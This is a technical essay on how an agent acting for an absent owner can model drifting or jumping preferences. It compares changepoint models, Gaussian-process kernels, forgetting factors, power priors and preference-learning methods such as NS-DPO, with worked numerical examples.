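An illness may change an owner's preferences about charities, travel and investments in the same month. Suppose an agent handles ten standing decisions, each with a hazard of 0.05 per month. After six months it should expect 2.6 of the ten preferences to have changed, whether they change separately or together. If they change separately, the chance that all ten are unchanged is only 5%. If a single event resets all of them, that chance is 74%, but there is a 26% chance that the agent knows nothing useful about any of the ten.

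Each piece of evidence is more informative when preferences change together. Learning that the owner has switched charities then gives the agent reason to doubt the other nine preferences, and one short question about any of the ten can check the rest. If preferences change separately, the switch is no evidence about the other nine. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) treats changes in environmental data as fully shared, tracking a single time since the last change for several measurements. An owner's preferences probably fall between the two extremes, since a new job might alter someone's travel plans without changing their views on charity.

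### What the agent can do when evidence resumes

Adams and MacKay's method tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change. The agent keeps a probability for every possible run length, and each new piece of evidence triggers the same steps:

1. For each run length, the agent calculates how probable the new evidence is, using only the evidence since that run began.
2. It multiplies the result by the run length's old probability and by the chance of no change. This gives the weight for a run that is one period longer.
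3. It repeats the multiplication with the chance of a change and adds up the results. This gives the weight for a run length of zero.
4. It rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

During an absence there is nothing to put into the first step, so the method only reproduces the survival function it started with.

The agent's assumption about how preferences change determines how much it updates on new evidence. Suppose the owner with the strong preference sends a letter praising B after six months, with the same likelihoods as before (0.3 if the owner prefers B, 0.1 if the owner prefers A). Under the jump model, the chance that the owner prefers B rises from 13% to 31%, and the chance that any change has occurred rises from 26% to 41%. Under the random walk, the chance that the owner prefers B rises from 1.2% to only 3.6%. A second, independent letter raises it to 57% for the jump agent,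 which would switch to B. The random-walk agent, at 10%, would keep paying A and would need about four letters in all to reach even odds.

The agent can't recover the date of the change from these letters, because a switch in the first week of the absence and one in the last week would produce the same evidence. It also can't easily tell whether the change was sudden or gradual, because after a long absence it sees only the owner's preferences at the start and at the end. The two kinds of change look different when evidence arrives continuously. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) found that its method took longer to detect a gradual change than an abrupt one of the same size, because evidence of the gradual change accumulated slowly.

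### Telling jumps from drift

The agent therefore has to learn before the absence which kind of change it is dealing with. Plotting the variance of past changes against the time between observations, which separates drift from daily moods, doesn't help here. For full redraws with hazard λ, the variance of the change over t months is

2 × (baseline variance) × (1 − e^(−λt))

A mean-reverting process with κ = λ and the same long-run spread gives the same curve, so even an agent that estimated the curve perfectly couldn't tell from the curve alone whether its owner's preferences drift or jump.

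The sizes of individual changes distinguish a drifting owner from a jumping one. With a baseline standard deviation of 1 and λ = 0.05, the drifting owner's margin typically moves by about 0.3 every month and by more than 1 only once in about sixty years. The jumping owner's margin doesn't move at all in 95% of months, but it moves by more than 1 about once every three and a half years. To tell the two apart, the agent needs frequent and fairly precise observations over a period long enough to include a jump, because before the first jump, a jumping owner is indistinguishable from one whose preferences are fixed.

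Koop and Potter treat the distinction between drift and sudden breaks as one of degree. A random walk has a small break in every period, and a conventional break model has a few large ones, so they built a model that can approximate both and fitted it to US inflation and economic growth. The result was much closer to continuous drift than to a single break. There appears to be no comparable work on one person's preferences. *PEARL* describes real preference drift as "typically gradual", and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses slowly changing user preferences as an example of gradual drift, but these are descriptions rather than measurements.

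Whether a change counts as sudden also depends on the length of the absence. In a further experiment, *PEARL* simulated users whose preferences shifted over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. If an owner's preferences shifted this way over three months, an agent in weekly contact would see gradual drift, but the same change would look like a jump to an agent that had been out of touch for two years.

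Most people's preferences presumably both drift and jump, and a model can combine the two. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, add occasional jumps of any size to a random walk. They also let observation errors persist from one reading to the next, as an owner's bad mood might last a week. Their method counts a step as a jump only if it is too large to explain as ordinary drift. They tested it on measurements from a probe lowered down a borehole, which Adams and MacKay had also used. Standard methods that assumed a constant level between jumps found far too many jumps, because they mistook small fluctuations for changes of rock. An agent that ignored drift could likewise mistake every small fluctuation in its owner's opinions for a change of mind, and would then set its hazard rate much too high.

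During an absence, the combined model with full redraws needs only one change to the mixture. The "unchanged" part widens as a random walk while its weight shrinks:

posterior after t months = e^(−λt) × Normal(m, s² + q²t) + (1 − e^(−λt)) × baseline

Even rare jumps matter a lot in this model when the preference is strong. If the owner has a margin of 2, q stays at 0.3 and the hazard falls to 0.01 (one change every eight years on average), the chance that the owner prefers B after six months is 4.1%. Jumps contribute 2.9 percentage points of that, and drift contributes the rest. An agent that had watched this owner closely for three years would probably never have seen a jump.

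## Has the person changed, or only the situation?

Drift and jumps both make knowledge about a familiar decision go out of date. An absent owner's agent will also face new decisions, for which it never learned the owner's preferences. Suppose an earthquake strikes while the owner is out of contact, and charities A and B both launch appeals for the survivors. The agent knows the owner preferred A for the monthly donation, but perhaps that was because of A's animal shelters, which have little to do with disaster relief. The owner might prefer B's appeal without having changed at all.

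This kind of uncertainty doesn't need time to build up. If the earthquake had struck an hour after last contact, the agent would have been almost as unsure what to do.

### Concept drift and covariate shift

Machine learning has names for both problems. Suppose a program has learned to predict an answer, Y, from a description of a case, X. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of cases, P(X), while the probability of each answer in a given case, P(Y|X), stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. For the agent, X describes the decision and Y is the owner's choice. The earthquake is a covariate shift, and an owner losing faith in A is concept drift.

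Some papers use these terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, even when only the cases change. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) proposes the term "pure covariate drift" for a change in the cases that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged.

A covariate shift causes mistakes because the agent learned what its owner wants from a few cases and has to guess about the rest. An agent that knew what its owner wanted in every possible case wouldn't make these mistakes.

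While the owner is away, the agent still sees the decisions it has to make, so it can notice that a case is new but not that the owner has changed. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) suggests using covariate shift (a change in the cases) as an early sign of concept drift (a change in the correct answers) when those answers arrive late or not at all. That works if one event causes both. Moving abroad, for example, might bring unfamiliar bills and also change what the owner cares about. But an earthquake can create new kinds of decisions without being any evidence that the owner's tastes have changed, and the owner's preferences can change while the decisions stay the same.

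The distinction also depends on what the agent includes in X. Suppose an owner loses a job and wants to stop donating. If X includes the owner's income, the case is new, but the rule connecting income to donations may not have changed. If X leaves income out, the same event is concept drift.

### A model with both

Let f(x, t) be the margin by which the owner prefers A to B in situation x at time t. We can model f as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) uses these processes to learn people's preferences from their choices. The kernel, a function that gives the covariance between the values at any two points, determines how much an answer in one situation reveals about another.

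Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, add change over time. At each step the whole function shrinks slightly and a fresh random function, g, replaces what it lost:

f(x, t + 1) = √(1 − ε) × f(x, t) + √ε × g(x, t + 1)

Here ε is between 0 and 1 and sets the rate of change. The covariance between two points is then a product of a situation kernel and a time kernel:

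covariance = k(x, x′) × (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2)

Bogunovic and colleagues mention the changing preferences of recommender-system users as one application, and *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) uses the same product of kernels. For a single situation, the time kernel gives the mean-reverting process described earlier, which reverts to the population average.

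In this worked example, the baseline has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every situation. The agent's evidence about the monthly donation is equivalent to one observation of 1.33 with a noise variance of 1/3, which reproduces the original posterior at last contact, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The time correlation halves every twelve months, which makes ε about 0.11 a month. The correlation between the owner's margins for the monthly donation and the earthquake appeal is 0.6. Both correlations are illustrative.

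If r is the situation correlation multiplied by the time correlation, the formulas of Bogunovic and colleagues reduce to

mean = r

variance = 1 − 0.75r²

| Decision | Age of evidence | r | Variance | Variance added | Chance that B is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly donation | New | 1 | 0.25 | – | 2.3% |
| Monthly donation | One year | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 29% |
| Earthquake appeal | New | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 24% |
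| Earthquake appeal | One year | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 38% |

The increases in variance can't simply be added together, because the total can't exceed the baseline's variance of 1. A year of absence adds 0.56 to the variance for the monthly donation but only 0.20 for the earthquake appeal, where the agent knew less to begin with.

In the model, handling the earthquake appeal on the day of last contact is as risky as making the monthly donation after just under nine months of silence, because the time correlation takes that long to fall to 0.6.

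A drawback of the product form is that preferences in every situation fade at the same rate. It also treats everything the agent knows as temporary. If half of the baseline variance instead came from tastes that never change, the chance of error for the monthly donation after a year would be 16% rather than 29%, and would never exceed 29%.

### Why choices alone can't separate the two

Suppose the owner returns after a year, hears about the earthquake and gives to B. The owner may have changed, or may always have been someone who would choose B for disaster relief. The agent can't tell which, because the model links the old evidence to the new choice only through r, the product of the situation correlation and the time correlation. An r of 0.3 could come from a situation correlation of 0.6 and a time correlation of 0.5, or from a situation correlation of 0.3 and no change in the owner. If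 every new choice comes with a new situation, more choices will improve the agent's estimate of r but won't let it separate the two correlations.

A change in context can easily look like a change in the person. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found that preferences in meat and vegetable purchases differed between meal times and other hours, and between discounted and full-price purchases, but found no significant difference between 2020 and 2021. One year is a short test, and food shopping is unusually habitual. Still, anyone who compared a shopper's discounted purchases in 2020 with full-price ones in 2021 could have mistaken the effect of the discount for a change in taste.

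To tell whether the owner or the situation has changed, the agent has to hold one of them fixed. If it repeats an old question after an absence, the situation is the same, so a different answer suggests that the owner has changed. If it asks a new question soon after last contact, the owner has had little time to change, so the answer shows how well the agent's knowledge carries over to new cases. The agent can also estimate the situation correlation without asking its owner, by comparing how other people answered the old and new questions on the same day, if it assumes that its owner resembles them.

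Repeating one question gives only weak evidence about whether the owner has changed. In the worked example, two answers a year apart would typically differ by 0.8 through noise alone and by 1.3 if the owner's preferences were also drifting. The agent would need many repeats to distinguish drift from noise reliably.

Even a clear reversal on a repeated question may reflect new information. The owner could still care about exactly the same things but have read that A wastes its money. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study a related problem. Researchers ask people for their preferences in advance and again later, when they may have learned something. They want to know whether people are time-inconsistent, meaning that their later choices go against their earlier plans for reasons other than new information. When options lie along a scale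 and people like them less the further they are from a favorite, the data rule out consistent preferences only if the later ranking of some pair is always the reverse of the earlier one, which is rare. Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can solve this problem where preferences can be "priced out", or roughly, measured in money.

A simpler option is for the agent to ask the owner why. The reason doesn't matter for next month's donation, but it does for other decisions. News that A wastes money affects only A, whereas a loss of interest in animals would affect every animal charity the owner supports.

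How long people take to choose also gives evidence about their preferences. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that, under certain assumptions about the randomness in people's choices, response times can reveal preferences between options a person has never chosen between. For example, an owner who instantly picks A over a third charity but hesitates before picking B over it probably prefers A to B. An agent that recorded these times before the owner left would be better prepared for new combinations of options.

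### Which question to ask

If the agent can ask its owner one question, the best question depends on the decision it faces. The table gives the variance after a year of absence, assuming the new answer is as precise as all the old evidence together.

| Decision | Before asking | After asking about the monthly donation again | After asking about the earthquake appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly donation | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
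| Earthquake appeal | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Repeating the old question almost fully restores the agent's knowledge about the monthly donation but helps little with the appeal. Even if the agent asked every day and learned the monthly donation margin exactly, its variance for the appeal would not fall below 0.64. Only a question about disaster relief could reduce it further.

Many systems instead make an instruction or permission expire after a fixed time. In this model, a six-month expiry lets the agent keep making the monthly donation until the chance of error reaches about 19%. It would also let the agent choose an earthquake appeal on the first day, when the chance of error is already 24%. And even if the owner's tastes never change, the agent will interrupt the owner every six months with a question whose answer it already knows. An expiry date protects against changes in the owner, but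 the agent also needs to test whether a new case resembles those it has asked about.

That test is only as reliable as the situation kernel. If the agent compares donations by amount but the owner cares about who receives the money, the agent could treat a gift to earthquake survivors as routine because the amount is the usual $50.

### Stable tastes

All of this assumes that the owner has a margin in every situation, whether or not anyone has asked about it. Economists and psychologists disagree about that, and their views lead to different advice for the agent.

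*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) defends the view that tastes are stable over time and similar between people. It attributes changes in behavior to changes in prices, incomes, skills and information. For example, someone who listens to a lot of good music learns to appreciate it, so they enjoy each hour of listening more. They then listen more, but their underlying taste for music appreciation is the same.

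One of their models describes a shopper who finds a cheap supplier and then keeps using it out of habit. The result of the search gradually goes out of date as that supplier's price rises relative to the market. If a search costs C, the item costs p and the price rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, then the best number of purchases between searches is roughly

√(2C/(δp))

If searching costs half as much as the item and the price rises by 1% per purchase, the shopper should search again after about ten purchases. An agent could follow the same rule without consulting its owner, because the information that went out of date was about the market.

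If Stigler and Becker are right, underlying tastes have a time correlation of 1 and are similar across people, so the agent could learn them from anyone. But the owner's choices would still become harder to predict, because the agent may not know that its owner has spent the past year learning to enjoy opera, or has lost a lot of money. It would have to keep track of its owner's skills, knowledge and income, which may be no easier than tracking tastes.

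In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis, that tastes are stable, can't be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. Its weakness is that almost any change of taste can be redescribed as a change in something else. To explain heroin addiction, they suppose that people use heroin to produce a commodity called "euphoria", which gets harder to produce the more of it they have consumed. Since heroin also alters the brain, a changed taste seems at least as natural an explanation.

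### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) summarizes it as the claim that people have coherent preferences but don't always act on them at first, and that their choices settle into a stable pattern with enough experience and good enough incentives.

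If Plott is right, the owner's experience with a kind of choice may matter more than the age of the evidence. A choice the owner made after two years of monthly donations should stay reliable for longer than one made in the first week. An inexperienced owner may also return with different answers because they learned, while away, what they had wanted all along.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) argue in *Preference Discovery* that people will never learn their tastes for some goods, because trying something new has a cost. According to *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), learning is less likely when something is rare, expensive or unappealing at first sight. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which participants were given artificial tastes for fictitious goods and could learn those tastes only by trying the goods. They learned most of their tastes but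 not all, and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. Few owners will have had much practice responding to earthquakes, so the agent shouldn't expect them to have a settled preference about how to respond.

In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel describe the evidence for the hypothesis as mixed. Sugden and his colleagues tested it by having people make the same choices repeatedly for real rewards, and found that violations of standard rational-choice theory often persisted.

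### Constructed preferences

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* argues that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which equivalent questions produce conflicting answers.

In one of these, at a Las Vegas casino, people chose between two bets. The first offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. They then gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

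If an owner chose A over B last year and now offers a larger sum to B, the reversal may come from asking for a sum instead of a choice, and an agent could easily mistake it for a change in preference. When the agent repeats a question to check for drift, it should therefore use the same wording and ask for the same type of answer.

Slovic's view implies that the owner may have no preference about the earthquake appeal until someone asks. The variance of 0.73 would then describe uncertainty about what the owner would say if asked in a particular way. The agent could still act on its prediction of that answer, but it would have less reason to claim that it was carrying out the owner's wishes.

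Slovic also reports that researchers eventually eliminated these reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which gives Plott some support. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply from marketing researchers, argues that the emphasis on construction may have gone too far and that people also have inherent preferences. Whether a preference is inherent or constructed probably depends on the decision. An owner who has donated to A every month for years probably has a real preference that the agent can remember, while one who has never thought about disaster relief may not.

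### Situations the owner has never been in

Owners sometimes leave instructions for situations they haven't experienced. Suppose a wealthy owner tells the agent, "If I ever become poor, keep donating." The owner then loses most of their money and can no longer be reached. The agent predicts that the owner, now poor, would rather spend the donation money on rent.

If the instruction rested on a factual mistake, such as a belief that the government refunds poor people's donations, the agent has good reason to discount it. Otherwise, following the instruction respects what the owner wanted at last contact but may bind them to past wishes they no longer agree with. The prediction may describe the owner's present wishes better, but no one has heard the owner express them.

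The prediction also depends on how the owner became poor. Someone ruined by medical bills may want different things from someone who lost the same amount gambling. A model that records only the owner's current wealth would treat both people the same. And if the agent can influence how the owner's circumstances change, it can influence the preference it is trying to predict.

When the agent can't tell what its owner would want in some situation, it has a reason to prevent that situation if possible. For example, it could build up a reserve while money is plentiful so that it never has to choose between the donation and the rent. Not every unfamiliar situation calls for this caution. If the owner moved to another country and kept the same income, the agent might have to learn a new currency and new tax rules, but it would have little reason to think the owner's wishes about the monthly donation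 had become ambiguous.

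## How much should old evidence about a person count?

In the models of drift and jumps, how fast confidence should fall follows from an assumption about how preferences change. Many systems skip the assumption and just give old evidence less weight. An agent might count ten two-year-old messages about charities as three fresh ones, without deciding whether its owner's preferences have drifted or changed suddenly. This method needs only one number, but any discount implies some model of change, and that model can be strange when no new evidence arrives.

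### Exponential forgetting

With exponential forgetting, the agent multiplies the weight of all its past evidence by a forgetting factor, γ, once per period. If γ is 0.95 and the period is a month, a message keeps 95% of its weight after one month, 54% after a year and 29% after two years.

Suppose the owner sends one message a month. The total weight of the agent's evidence then approaches

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

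With γ = 0.95, the weights add up to 20, so the agent is about as certain as if it had only 20 fresh messages. Engineers call this total the effective memory. It isn't a cutoff, since messages at least 20 months old still carry 36% of the total weight.

For a normal posterior, weight corresponds to precision, which is 1 divided by the variance V. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up, so multiplying the weight of every piece by γ multiplies the total precision by γ. The variance becomes V/γ, and

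V/γ = V + (1/γ − 1)V

A random walk's prediction step adds q² to the variance V each month, and forgetting divides V by γ, so the two have the same effect when q² = (1/γ − 1)V. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, a review of methods for keeping medical predictions up to date, writes the predicted variance both ways, as a sum and as a quotient. *Forgetting Strategies*, in the documentation of the bayesianbandits software library, gives the added noise as (1 − γ)V, which is correct only if V is the variance after forgetting. If V = 0.25 is the variance before forgetting and γ = 0.95, the correct formula gives 0.0132 and the library's gives 0.0125, but with γ = 0.5 the library's formula gives only half the correct amount.

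Exponential forgetting works well while the owner stays in touch. Suppose each monthly message is a reading of the margin with a noise variance of 5. The agent's variance settles at 5 × (1 − γ) = 0.25, where each new message removes exactly as much variance as a month of forgetting adds. Because the agent's variance is then constant, forgetting adds the same amount of noise each month, which makes it exactly equivalent to a random walk.

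### Forgetting when no evidence arrives

While the principal is absent, no messages arrive to reduce the variance that forgetting adds. With a monthly forgetting factor γ, each month adds noise in proportion to the current variance, so a starting variance V grows exponentially, reaching V/γ^t after t months. A random walk that adds the first month's noise again every month gives V + t(1/γ − 1)V, which grows linearly.

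Starting from V = 0.25 with γ = 0.95, forgetting gives a variance of 0.46 after 12 months, close to the random walk's 0.41. After 60 months the variances are 5.4 and 1.04, and after 120 months they are 118 and 1.8. If the mean margin is 1, the expected loss from paying charity A after 60 months is 0.51 under forgetting and 0.09 under the random walk. An agent that weighed the larger loss against the disruption of interrupting its owner would interrupt far too readily.

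Control engineers call this problem covariance windup. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) describes it for recursive least squares, a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive, in which parts of the variance "may become unbounded". It can happen even when the principal is still in contact. If an owner writes every month about donations but never about travel, the agent's uncertainty about travel keeps growing while its uncertainty about donations stays level.

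The variance has no upper limit because the method also discounts what the agent believed before it had any evidence. In *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023), the estimate minimizes a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by a power of the forgetting factor according to its age. The starting belief is another squared error in that sum, so its weight also shrinks, and the agent eventually forgets that a margin of 50 is absurd.

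### Power priors

Statisticians who design clinical trials face a similar question when they want to use patients from an earlier trial without treating them as equal to new ones. Their usual tool is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the result by an initial prior:

power prior for θ ∝ (likelihood of the old data given θ)^a₀ × initial prior for θ

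Here θ is the quantity the agent wants to estimate, such as the margin. With a₀ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with a₀ = 0 the old data have no effect. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* argues against values above 1, because it rarely makes sense to weight old data more heavily than current data. An absent owner's agent has no current data, so its posterior is the same as the power prior.

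*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the result as if the analysis included a₀ × n₀ patients from an earlier study with n₀ patients, and this number is the effective sample size. If the agent sets a₀ to γ^age, with γ = 0.95 per month, ten answers that are 24 months old count as 10 × 0.95²⁴, or about 2.9. Answers of different ages need different powers, and *BayesPPDSurv* (2024) gives the version with a separate a₀ for each old dataset. Five answers that are 24 months old and five that are 6 months old count as about 5.1 in total.

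For choices between two options, the power prior just multiplies the counts by a₀, according to *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*. Suppose the owner chose A on eight of those ten occasions, and let θ be the share of occasions on which the owner would choose A. If the initial prior treats every share as equally likely, the full ten answers give θ a Beta(9, 3) distribution, a standard distribution for unknown shares, with a mean of 75%. Multiplying by a₀ reduces the eight choices of A to 2.3 and the two choices of B to 0.6, which lowers the mean to 68%.

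A power prior's weakness is that it sets no limit on how much old evidence can count. A thousand answers from two years ago would count as 292 fresh ones, so the agent would be nearly certain of what its owner wants today. If the owner's preferences follow a random walk, those answers reveal almost exactly what the owner wanted two years ago, but not how far the owner has drifted since. With q² = 0.0132 and a noise variance of 5 per answer, ten answers that old count as 6.1 fresh ones, a thousand count as 15.6, and no number of them can count as more than 15.8. At the same γ, a power prior therefore discounts a few old answers too heavily and a large number far too lightly.

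### Returning to the baseline

Stabilized forgetting, which Kulhavý and Zarrop developed, fixes the windup problem by putting something back for whatever the agent forgets. In each period without new evidence,

new posterior ∝ (old posterior)^γ × (fallback distribution)^(1 − γ)

After t periods, the power on the original posterior is γ^t. The power on the fallback is 1 − γ^t, because another step turns it into γ(1 − γ^t) + (1 − γ) = 1 − γ^(t+1). Now suppose that the fallback is the initial prior. By Bayes' rule the original posterior is proportional to likelihood × prior, so after t periods

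posterior ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(γ^t) × prior^(1 − γ^t) = likelihood^(γ^t) × prior

which is a power prior with a₀ = γ^t. When evidence has arrived at several dates, each piece gets its own power, γ^age. Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors*, prove the equivalence for repeated updating.

The table shows all three methods applied to the donation example, using the same γ of 0.95 and a baseline with mean 0 and variance 1.

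| Months since last contact | Exponential forgetting | Random walk | Stabilized forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 (2.3%) | 0.25 (2.3%) | 0.25 (2.3%) |
| 12 | 0.46 (7.1%) | 0.41 (5.9%) | 0.38 (9.1%) |
| 24 | 0.86 (14.0%) | 0.57 (9.2%) | 0.53 (19.7%) |
| 60 | 5.4 (33.4%) | 1.04 (16.3%) | 0.88 (43.1%) |
| 120 | 118 (46.3%) | 1.83 (23.0%) | 0.99 (49.7%) |

*Variance of the margin and, in brackets, the chance that the owner now prefers B. Calculated from the formulas above, with the random walk's noise held at its first-month value.*

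Stabilized forgetting gives the smallest variance and the largest chance of error, because it moves the mean towards zero as the evidence fades. Mean reversion to the population average does the same.

Power priors and stabilized forgetting both return to the baseline because they never discount it. This is reasonable, since what the agent knows about people in general doesn't go out of date when one owner stops writing. Suppose that 80% of people prefer charity A. After five years, stabilized forgetting puts the chance that this owner prefers B at 18%, rising toward 20%. Exponential forgetting puts it at 33%, rising toward 50%, because it is also discarding the fact that A is popular. Kárný's *Optimized Geometric Pooling of Probabilities for Information Fusion and Forgetting* describes stabilized forgetting as returning the forgotten part of the prior, which he considers important when the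 data carry no information.

Stabilized forgetting and the jump model both combine the old posterior with the baseline. The jump model takes a weighted sum of the two curves, while stabilized forgetting multiplies them, so its result is large only where both curves are large. For the owner with the strong preference, the jump model gave a 13% chance after six months that the owner prefers B. Stabilized forgetting with the same 74% weight on the old posterior gives about 0.05%. An agent that needs to allow for sudden changes of mind shouldn't rely on a forgetting factor to do so.

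The theory behind stabilized forgetting explains this result. Masegosa and colleagues build on earlier work that limits how far the agent's distribution can move in one period, rather than modeling change directly. Within that limit, the method uses the distribution closest to an uninformative prior to avoid understating the uncertainty. This gives the stabilized forgetting formula, with a tighter limit producing a larger γ. Such a limit suits an owner whose preferences change gradually.

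### Discounting old preferences in language-model training

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. The principal here is a population rather than one owner. Developers collect comparisons over long periods, and standard methods weight old and new ones equally. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) add a forgetting factor to direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a model directly on comparisons, and call the result NS-DPO, for "non-stationary".

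For each comparison, let h measure how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one:

h = τ × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to it, and τ is a scaling constant. Training minimizes

loss = ∑ −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

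where t is the date of the comparison, T is the present and σ is the logistic function, which converts h into a probability between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. Multiplying a log-likelihood by a number is the same as raising the likelihood to that power, so NS-DPO treats each comparison as a power prior would, with a₀ determined by its age.

Son and colleagues don't assume that preferences drift or jump. They assume only that the total movement of the ideal model's parameters over the whole period stays below a known limit, B, which they call the variation budget. A population could use up the budget in one day or spread it over years. For a simplified class of models with d parameters, they prove a bound on the loss of reward when

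γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas the bound for methods that assume fixed preferences shrinks with the square root. If B stays the same, halving the guaranteed loss therefore takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times as much.

They first tested NS-DPO on artificial preferences that stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually for 33 more and then stayed fixed again. The formula above gives an ideal γ of about 0.94 for this test. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of new comparisons correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value hardly mattered. A version that dropped all data older than a cutoff did about as well with the right cutoff, but its accuracy depended more on that choice.

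The tests with a real language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, also used simulated drift. In one, the training labels moved gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, while methods without discounting reached about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, barely helped. In another test, the labels switched abruptly from one automated judge to another, and NS-DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most labels. When the switch came at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the data reflected the new preferences, but with γ = 0.95 those data carried 65% of the weight. When preferences didn't change at all, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO.

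These results show that discounting helps when preferences change in the ways Son and colleagues simulated, but not how fast real preferences change. In a third set of tests, where the labels shifted from favoring helpfulness to favoring safety, Son and colleagues also set γ with a formula that includes the date of the change, which a real developer wouldn't know.

NS-DPO also can't account for a period without new evidence. If no new comparisons arrive for a year, every weight in the loss shrinks by the same factor, so the model that minimizes the loss stays the same. The method discounts older comparisons relative to newer ones, but it never treats all of them as unreliable. The mathematical analysis, however, adds a fixed penalty on large parameters. With that penalty, the model would gradually move back towards a default as the weights shrink, much as a power prior moves back towards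 its initial prior.

### Forgetting only some preferences

A single γ makes all of the agent's evidence lose weight at the same rate. Suppose the right monthly γ is 0.85 for an owner's taste in restaurants and 0.99 for their choice of charity. After two years, evidence about restaurants should keep 2% of its weight and evidence about the charity 79%. A shared γ of 0.95 leaves both at 29%.

*PEARL* describes an algorithm meant to discount only outdated evidence. It represents each choice with 128 numerical features and tracks how much evidence it has about each combination of them. Every observation reduces the uncertainty about the relevant combination. If a prediction's error is larger than the recent average for that user, the algorithm adds uncertainty back for that combination alone, in proportion to the squared error. A cap keeps it from becoming less certain than it was before it saw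 any data. *PEARL* estimates that when only about five features' worth of preferences have changed, discounting all evidence equally adds roughly 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary.

The main test used data from 1,500 people who had rated responses from 21 language models. After training, the experimenters reversed the ratings of half the people, then let each method pick responses and learn from the results. Ratings ran from 0 to 1.

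| Method | Average rating after ten passes through the data |
|---|---|
| *PEARL* | 0.641 |
| Same method without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Uniform forgetting, γ = 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Always choosing the current favorite | 0.601 |
| Uniform forgetting, γ = 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Choosing at random | 0.542 |
| Never updating after training | 0.541 |

When the experimenters reversed the preferences of 75% of the users, the system that never updated scored 0.480, compared with 0.537 for random choice. When preferences were stable, *PEARL* scored 0.681 and always choosing the current favorite scored 0.684, so selective forgetting barely lowered the score.

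The evidence for selective forgetting within one person is weaker than it looks from these figures. The test reversed all of the affected users' preferences and left the other users' alone, so it didn't show what happens when only some of a person's preferences change. In the version where preferences shifted over three rounds, selective forgetting raised the final score only from 0.639 to 0.641. The benefits also took time to appear, which matters because an owner who gets back in touch may answer only a few questions before leaving again. After a single pass through the data, *PEARL* had no significant lead over always choosing the current favorite when half the users were reversed, and it was slightly worse when a quarter were.

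*PEARL* forgets only after a surprise, so it forgets nothing during an absence. *SIFt-RLS* also forgets nothing then, because it discounts old evidence only about the things that new data concern. This prevents windup when an owner writes about donations but not travel. With no new data, however, it keeps the old posterior unchanged, as if the owner's preferences were fixed. Before an expected absence, an agent needs to set a separate rate of forgetting for each kind of preference.

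### Choosing the discount

A smaller forgetting factor γ makes an estimate respond faster to change but also makes it noisier, because it averages over fewer observations. *Robust Polarization-Domain Adaptive Anti-Jamming via Forgetting-Factor Covariance Estimation and Adaptive Diagonal Loading*, a paper on resisting radio jamming, proves that the estimate eventually lags behind its target by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change per period. With γ = 0.95 and monthly periods, the maximum lag is 19 times the largest monthly change.

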